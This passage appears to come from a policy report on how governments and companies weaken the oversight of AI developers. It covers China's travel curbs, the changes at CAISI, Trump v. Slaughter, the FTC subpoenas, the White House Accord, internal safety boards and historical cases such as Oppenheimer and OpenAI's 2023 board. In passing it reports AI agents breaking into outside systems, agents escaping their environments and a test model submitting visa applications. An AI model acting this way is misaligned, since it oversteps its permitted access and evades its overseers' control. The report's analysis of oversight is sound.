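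Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing had objected to Manus's American buyer, but in Ant's case to the business itself. This would explain why Manus recovered within months and Ant took years. She also thinks the reorganisation ties Manus more closely to Beijing. The reported exit ban was probably the state's strongest means of pressure, because moving a company abroad does little to protect founders who return to China for a meeting. But Manus has no large model of its own and relies on other developers' models, so its case is only indirect evidence about what would happen to a frontier developer.

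### Travel limits on AI staff

The published rules on leaving China are narrower than the restrictions that journalists describe. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar a citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on exports or technology transfer in a way that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security" (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Officials must normally give him written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can skip this if telling him could affect national security. The regulation states no time limit for this kind of ban.

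CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese export-control organisation, connects the regulation to the reported exit ban on Manus's chief executive and describes the regulation as a clear legal basis for such measures. The regulation came too late to authorise that ban, but a 2012 law already allowed exit bans on broad national security grounds. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stresses that the regulation does not introduce a general requirement to get approval before travelling.

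Bloomberg reported in May that officials had told selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before going abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried in The Straits Times). Officials chose people for their importance to the country rather than their seniority. By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some of these people, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

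Both reports rest on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to either. If the reports are accurate, an engineer who is refused permission may have no written decision to appeal. China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, and it has some reason to add AI researchers if it fears losing its best technology. But the restrictions also give ambitious engineers a reason to leave early in their careers, so China may lose some of them sooner.

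### Military use of DeepSeek's models

In June 2025 a senior US official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue. The official said People's Liberation Army procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times. DeepSeek did not comment, and the official published no evidence that the company had helped willingly.

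Public documents show that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models, but not that the company helps it do so. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to the models, and a state-owned arms maker advertised a military vehicle that uses one. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the PLA can download and alter a model without asking the company. Researchers linked to the PLA had already done this with Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

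DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, also banned military use "in any way". A month later, the company released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such ban. Nothing public suggests that the state asked for the change, and software developers generally prefer the simpler licence. Even the V3 licence would not have hindered the PLA much.

### How companies limit the state's control

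In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have been very hard to obey. Developers would have had to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and, if a model produced forbidden content, retrain it within three months to prevent a repeat. Companies and academics objected. The final version, which seven agencies issued in July, asked developers to take effective measures to improve data quality, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted research not offered to the public as a service, but it kept the political limits on content. Companies could evidently get the rules changed where their objections were practical and the government also wanted a strong AI industry.

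Officials do not all want the same thing, either. Cities compete to attract AI companies with subsidies and cheap computing power, so a founder who dislikes the terms in one city can try another. The government also lets companies fail. Wang reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years, which suggests that Beijing does not manage each of them closely. And the state needs private engineers, because the country's best-known models came from companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba rather than from ministries. Xi invited both Liang and Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, just over four years after the state halted Ant's listing.

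### Refusing in public

Some American powers are as drastic on paper as China's, such as the one behind the export letter of June 2026, but Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public, sue and stay in business. In China, Ma lost control of his company after criticising his regulators once, and Manus's founders do not appear to have protested publicly.

The comparison is incomplete because quiet refusals leave no record. Chinese companies may turn down officials more often than outsiders know, as DeepSeek's return to Nvidia's chips suggests. But a company that can refuse only in private depends on officials needing it. Their need may be enough to protect its engineering decisions and profits. It would offer little protection to a developer that wanted to stop the army or the security services from using its models, because they would lose nothing by overruling the developer.

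## Capture of external oversight bodies

An American developer that refuses officials can usually do so in public, because courts, regulators and outside testers don't all answer to the official it refused. That protection depends on those bodies staying independent. A government seldom has to abolish an overseer to disable or redirect it, because it has at least five other ways:

1. Change the mission, so that some danger is no longer the overseer's business.
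2. Choose or remove the head, which also warns the successor.
3. Cut the money or staff until the overseer can test only a few models, or test them badly.
4. Limit its access to models, or let developers limit it.
5. Move its powers to a friendlier body and leave the old one with little to do.

Governments also do all of these for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or ending a dispute over jurisdiction. A useful check is whether the overseer then stops doing something it used to do.

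### The US testing centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and can't give AI companies orders. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security. He also asked it to serve as the industry's contact point in government and to resist burdensome foreign rules. The centre now had to both help the industry and test its products, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But it kept its work on the risks of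 cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, so its mission changed less than the new name suggested.

Leadership changes at CAISI did more damage. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman was still filling in while also running NIST, a large agency.

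The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has lost staff. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that the company does not fear its tests.

The centre's powers are also moving to the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.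 Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre also had its third name in 18 months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

There is a decent argument for the move. A ten-million-dollar unit inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, and some people quoted by the Associated Press think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre also had no legal independence to lose, since the commerce secretary could always overrule it.

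Nobody has produced evidence that the White House altered or suppressed a particular finding, and the secrecy of the administration's new testing framework might explain why the reports stopped. But a testing centre that publishes nothing can't act as a public check. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, a published report would have shown whether the centre's researchers agreed with the Commerce Department or with Anthropic.

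Access is the exception among the five. The centre has a role in the new framework for testing models before release, and Anthropic promised in June to give government evaluators more access. The centre may well have access to more models than it did in 2024, even as the public sees less of its findings.

### Why Collin Burns lost his job

The White House had Burns removed after it realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. On one view, governments should do this to prevent industry capture. Burns would have led the tests of Anthropic's models and its rivals'. Even if he were fair, OpenAI or xAI could have blamed a bad result on his loyalty to Anthropic. His replacement, Fall, had built his career in government science and at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, and had no obvious tie to a frontier developer.

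But governments normally handle this kind of conflict through recusal. Federal ethics rules generally bar an official for a year from matters that involve a recent employer, and Burns could have left Anthropic's models to a deputy. That would have been awkward in such a small office, but possible. The administration has also accepted closer ties to industry elsewhere. David Sacks was a venture capitalist when Trump made him AI czar, and Scott Kupor, who now helps lead the government's AI task force, used to run much of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

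In April the administration was fighting Anthropic in two courts. Months earlier, Sacks had accused the company of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", so some officials may sincerely have seen a former Anthropic researcher as part of that strategy. It would be easier to believe that they were applying a general rule if they had written one down or had also turned away someone from a company they favored.

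On the available evidence, hostility to Anthropic explains the removal better than concern about conflicts of interest, though both could have played a part. The effect on the next director is the same either way. Anyone qualified to run the centre has probably worked for a frontier developer or hopes to, and now knows that the White House may object to their choice of developer.

### The British institute

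Britain also changed its institute's name and mission, four months before Lutnick did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a partnership with Anthropic that day on using AI in public services, which gave ministers a reason to want good relations with a company their institute tests.

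Critics feared that the UK's AI Security Institute would become too lenient with developers. It did stop working on bias, so people whom biased models treat unfairly have lost a potential ally in government. But the institute kept most of its leaders and continued to publish research and test results, including findings unflattering to developers. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models and reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried.

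So an overseer can still function after its mission changes if it keeps its staff, budget and freedom to publish. But the British institute has no more legal protection than the American one. It is part of a government department, developers give it access voluntarily, and a later minister could silence it without asking Parliament.

### The president's power to remove regulators

Congress has long tried to protect some regulators from the president. When it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it gave the five commissioners staggered seven-year terms and let the president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, in 1933 because they disagreed about policy. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United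 States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on removal because it regarded the FTC's work as mainly legislative and judicial, not executive.

Trump tested *Humphrey's Executor* in March 2025 by firing the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote to them that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

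Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that the FTC uses that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it for him. Only then, he wrote in a passage quoted by Texas Standard, do officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people". This is a strong democratic argument, because a voter who dislikes what a regulator does to AI companies can vote against the president but not against a commissioner with five years left to serve.

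Writing for the three dissenters, Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that Congress had relied on independent commissions since 1887. She also asked why only the Federal Reserve should keep its protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the dissenters and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known the president would control them.

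The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve ruling, issued on the same day, as upholding the governors' protection from removal, but *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let one governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. Both accounts say the Court relied on the Federal Reserve's unusual history, which a new AI regulator would not have.

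*Slaughter* made no difference to CAISI, whose director never had any protection from removal. It matters more for the regulator that many people in AI policy want Congress to create, which would have binding powers and some independence from the White House. Congress can probably still give a federal agency either of these, but not both.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC lost its independence just as it was starting to investigate frontier developers. Its inquiry began in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agency confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency wants documents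 on the incidents and on the companies' safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to question their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

This is proper work for a consumer protection agency, and few other federal bodies can compel a developer to answer. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also helps lead the White House's AI task force, and the president can now dismiss him for any reason. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects the *Slaughter* ruling to allow more direct White House influence over the agency's consumer protection priorities. If the FTC treats Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the reason was stronger evidence or the president's anger. So far it has treated the two companies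 alike, which is evidence against a motive of revenge.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The FTC may simply want evidence that METR holds from working with both companies. But answering a federal investigation is expensive for a small organisation, and the inquiry may make other evaluators more careful about what they publish. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that monitors news outlets, because she found that the agency was probably retaliating for the group's reporting on X. No public evidence suggests the same motive in the METR inquiry.

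### Federal efforts to override state laws

State officials are harder for a president to control because he can't fire them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has required safety audits, and California has since created a process for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

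The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such regulation from a budget bill, and in December Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the state laws he considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for a proposed federal law that would replace state rules with a national standard but leave child safety laws in place.

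Only Congress, a court or an agency acting under a valid statute can cancel a state law, so the executive order worked by putting pressure on state legislators. They had to consider whether an AI bill would bring a lawsuit or make the state lose its broadband grant. The pressure evidently had limits, since states were still passing AI laws in autumn 2026.

Trump has a reasonable case for national rules. A developer can't easily sell one model in California and another in Texas, so the strictest large state in effect regulates the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Fifty reporting systems would also burden a small company far more than OpenAI. But Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to NPR's report, carried in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Without one, striking down the state laws would leave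 developers with fewer binding duties and no new overseer. Trump's order also looks doubtful by Carpenter's standard, which measures the public interest by enacted statutes, because it presses states to give up laws that Congress twice declined to forbid. The lawsuits are the most defensible part of the order because a judge decides whether each state law stands.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after weeks of alarm over escaped agents, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

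- internal controls on models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and attempts by a model to hack other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work and fix any faults
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from both

These steps are better on paper than what some companies had, but they are voluntary, and the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law. The board committee belongs to the company, and the published summaries don't explain who decides whether an auditor is independent enough. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies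 to tell us they've done their work". He thought officials should be able to verify compliance themselves. CAISSI would be the obvious agency to do this, but it would need far more than $10 million a year.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since private plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House may let developers create a self-regulatory organisation. US stockbrokers have one, but a federal agency with legal powers supervises it.

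### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and keep America in the lead. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

| Official | Main post | Role in the Force |
|---|---|---|
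| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair, and joint head of the group that implements the Accord |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Vice chair, reporting and response |
| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman | Vice chair, law enforcement and responsibility |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the government's personnel office | Vice chair, critical infrastructure |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science council | Outside participant, leads the risk study |

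Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as an outside participant. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

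The Force has no evident power to give a company orders. Clayton told CNBC that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The science council's study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, although the reported charter has the Force consider legally requiring developers to tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter also commits the Force to preventing overregulation and "regulatory capture", according to Deutsche Welle's Hindi report. Officials who share Sacks's view of Anthropic would presumably count safety rules written with that company's help as regulatory capture.

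*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force had already warned companies it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The government has good reason to want to know about such an incident immediately, but the Force did not specify a deadline, a rule or a penalty. Its members include the head of the FTC, which was investigating Anthropic, and Michael, who had argued for excluding Anthropic from defence work. This makes it hard for a company in Anthropic's position to tell whether the Force is requesting notification or ordering it.

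Michael's reporting system has a related problem. Safety reporting works best when a company can admit a fault without giving a hostile official something to use against it. For this reason, airlines and pilots in the United States send many of their reports to NASA instead of their regulator. Under the plan, an Anthropic engineer's discovery that a model had escaped its test environment would trigger a notice to Michael. The company may report anyway, since being caught concealing the escape would be worse, but a neutral recipient would make the decision easier.

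Supporters of the Force can rightly say that somebody has to coordinate a dozen agencies, that its leaders hold real powers in their main jobs, and that a president facing a new danger can't wait years for Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, rightly objected that it lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. The Force is unobjectionable as a temporary committee to advise the president, but it would be a poor replacement for an overseer, because every check on developers would then depend on people who report to the president and whom he can dismiss.

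### Capture by the industry

Companies can also capture these bodies, which is the danger Stigler described. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how developers influence regulation in the United States. The experts worried mostly that this influence could lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information.

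The study is a good guide to where to look, but its numbers show only how many experts mentioned each channel of influence. They don't measure how much any channel changed policy, so they fall short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Such proof is rare for agenda-setting, because a rule that officials never considered doesn't appear in any file.

Legislators who oversee AI developers may owe their seats to election spending by one of those developers. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who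 want stricter rules. The risk to oversight exists whichever side wins, even if some readers find one side's aims much better.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models. A testing body with no legal right to a model has to stay on good terms with the company that provides it, and may be tempted to soften a report or delay it until after launch. This isn't inevitable, since the British institute has been willing to publish failures in developers' safeguards. A small nonprofit that lost access to one large developer's models would probably find it harder to be so frank.

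People also move between the government institutes and the AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Rishi Sunak, who founded the British one as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year. Several of the British institute's senior scientists came from Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Governments would struggle to test frontier models without such people, because few others know how. But an evaluator may be lenient with a possible future employer. Making officials wait before joining a company they tested would reduce this risk, though a long wait would deter applicants, who can earn several times a government salary elsewhere.

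### Fixed terms, removal for cause and a legal right of access

A fixed term would help protect a troublesome director from a minister who quietly declines to renew the appointment. A fixed term alone would not prevent a dismissal; Slaughter was dismissed despite having a seven-year term. It also doesn't help when the post is vacant. CAISSI has spent months under an acting head, who has no term and strong reason to avoid trouble. The centre would benefit more from a rule that the deputy automatically takes over and a deadline for nominating a successor than from a longer term.

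Burns would have been harder to dismiss over his last job if the law had allowed his removal only for cause. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't give that protection to the head of a federal agency that makes rules or brings cases against companies. Protection for the head of an office that only tests models and reports has a better chance of being upheld because, as Gibson Dunn points out, the Court accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. The Court also left open whether the president can directly remove lower officials whom a department head appoints.

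The third remedy, a legal right of access to models, conflicts with the second. A right of access would end evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill, which is probably the most useful single change to their position. But an office that can compel OpenAI to hand over a model for testing has power over a private company, and the Court might call that power executive and put the office back under the president's control. Congress could try to separate enforcement from testing by having the FTC or the Commerce Department enforce access while a protected office tests the models. The president could then block enforcement, but he would have to do it openly.

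Congress could also house the testers itself, as it does the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The president appoints the GAO's head for a 15-year term but can't remove him. Such an office could not regulate companies, and it would need laboratories, clearances and well-paid engineers that Congress has shown little sign of wanting to fund. Representative Jay Obernolte has a more modest proposal, which would make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST by law. That would protect CAISI from abolition, but it could still be left under an acting director or say nothing publicly for a year.

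Congress can also regulate how an agency works. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules, and lists quorums and supermajority votes among the options that remain. But a quorum requirement can also stop an agency from working. When Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board no longer had enough members to decide cases.

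A duty to publish is simpler. A statute could require the centre to release a summary of each test within, say, 60 days of a model's launch, with a classified annex for Congress where details would help attackers. Officials could still appoint a timid director or leave the centre short of staff, but they could not stop the reports without breaking the law. A thin or late report would also give Congress something specific to ask about.

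## How internal safety boards, teams and employees are overruled

The people who check models inside a company usually see problems before regulators do, but they depend on its executives for their jobs, information and computing power. Their options when they object depend on which of four powers they have.

A formal veto is the strongest power an internal safety body can have. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can halt a release. Its members would lose that power if someone replaced them or rewrote the rule that grants it. They might also be afraid to use it if enough people threatened to leave.

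A team without a veto may control a step required before a launch, such as a safety test. Executives can give that step to another team or allow too little time to do it properly.

Some groups have neither power but know things that managers don't, which makes their objections risky to ignore. Managers can find experts who disagree with the group, or withhold the facts it would need to reply.

Staff can threaten to quit or speak out. The threat works best when many of them act together and the company can't easily replace them. Secrecy rules and agreements not to criticise an employer weaken it.

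### The hydrogen bomb advisers

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear monopoly after World War II, had a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Commissioner Lewis Strauss urged his colleagues to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super".

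Eight of the advisers met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They supported other work on nuclear weapons, asking for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use in battle, and they gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. They objected to it because its power had no upper limit and using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale. Six wrote that it "should never be produced" and that existing bombs would be enough to retaliate with. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing" but would have made an American promise not to develop it conditional on a Soviet one.

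The commissioners split three to two in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), their November memo to President Harry Truman. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed development "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. The memo explained that the commissioners ordinarily decided for themselves, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of weapon. This decision seemed so momentous that they understandably felt obliged to refer it to the president, but doing so gave up their control of the one step that had been theirs.

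Supporters of the bomb also took their case to Truman. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, talked to the physicist Edward Teller and then to Strauss. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word rebuttal of the advisers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to.

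Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, also argued that the commission was competent to judge whether the bomb would work, how long it would take and how much bomb material it would need, but that the bomb's military value was a question for the Defense Department. He had a point, because the advisers had argued largely from morality and world opinion, which physicists understand no better than other people do. Hewlett and Duncan think the advisers lost the protection they had enjoyed as technical experts by arguing this way.

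They would have had difficulty arguing about military value instead. Fermi tried in December, pointing out that few targets were big enough to need such a bomb. But commission officials complained that the military had full access to their technical information and gave them almost no military estimates in return.

Truman had asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson for a joint recommendation. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs wrote a detailed critique of the advisers' position, and Johnson sent it to Truman without going through Lilienthal or Acheson, according to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*. Lilienthal asked whether he could show the critique to Oppenheimer. On 23 January he learned that Truman considered it "confidential advice to the President", so the advisers never could answer it.

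The three men met Truman on 31 January for seven minutes, by Lilienthal's count. Lilienthal objected that nobody had examined the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Truman replied that a quiet study might have been possible if a senator had not mentioned the bomb on television, but that public excitement now left him no choice. He announced the same day that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

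Truman's order fell short of the all-out effort the advisers had opposed, because the commission first had to find out whether the hydrogen bomb could work. But Johnson had removed a clause that would have put off any decision on producing it until that was known. When Lilienthal told the advisers that afternoon, they learned that they also had to stay silent in public. Some wanted to resign, but Lilienthal urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest.

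Historians still disagree about whether Truman decided well. The physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975) that the advisers had been "basically correct", since the United States could have waited and still caught up with a Soviet bomb. Coffey thinks following their advice would have made no real difference, because the Soviet Union was already working on its own weapon and would eventually have succeeded. Truman's procedure is harder to defend than his decision, because letting eight advisers with security clearances answer a critique of their report would have delayed him by perhaps a week.

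### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

Strauss left the commission in 1950 and returned as its chairman in 1953. That December the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and a board heard his case the following spring. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room during some of the evidence. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The commission's attorney, Roger Robb, quoted the 1949 report to him. According to a transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the words "should never be produced" opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

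The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that its commissioners had voted four to one on 29 June 1954 to deny J. Robert Oppenheimer access to secrets. Strauss voted with the majority. Only Smyth, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, voted to restore Oppenheimer's clearance.

The majority opinion cited Oppenheimer's character and communist associations, and said his views on the bomb had played no part. He had admitted lying to security officers during the war, so the official grounds had a factual basis. But the hearing board had called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing", and other government scientists could reasonably conclude that unwelcome advice might later count against them. The Energy Department vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died.

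### OpenAI's board, November 2023

OpenAI's directors had much more formal power than Truman's advisers. They controlled the company through a nonprofit, owed nothing to its investors and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them and that this had hindered their oversight.

One of their complaints concerned safety reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. If this account is right, the board could not rely on what management told it about safety.

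Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, openly backed him, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). It also offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

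This override came from an investor and the staff, with no government involved. Nvidia's directors gave in about as quickly in 2026, but they faced a president as well as employees and a falling share price.

The crisis may not have been about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision to remove Altman. It also found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, that they had acted within their discretion, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only the summary, and the board that commissioned the review had been appointed under the deal that brought Altman back. Still, no public evidence suggests that the directors were trying to stop a particular dangerous model.

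The board also handled the dismissal badly. It warned almost nobody, gave no examples of the dishonesty it alleged, and had no successor the staff would accept. A better-prepared board might have held out longer, but it would still have needed people willing to run the company.

### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

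Spreading safety researchers through a company can make sense, because a separate team may hear about a product too late to change it. OpenAI said the safety work would continue. But nobody outside its management could enforce its promise of computing power, and the company published no schedule that would have shown whether it was keeping that promise.

That May, reporters also discovered that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. For some, those shares were most of their wealth. Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the terms. Until then, the people best placed to warn the public could have lost a great deal of money by doing so.

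### Project Maven

Employees have occasionally stopped a military contract. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the AI. Most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published limits on weapons and surveillance work, which it dropped in 2025.

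The signatories were only about 5% of the workforce, but Google had little reason to fight them. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although managers hoped for much more later, and the company was competing hard for the researchers most likely to object.

Robert Work, who had launched Maven as deputy defence secretary, argued that the same software might save the lives of soldiers and civilians. The military kept Maven despite the protest. Palantir and other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into one of the military's main AI systems. But the protest did change Google's own conduct for about seven years.

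### Letters and resignations in 2026

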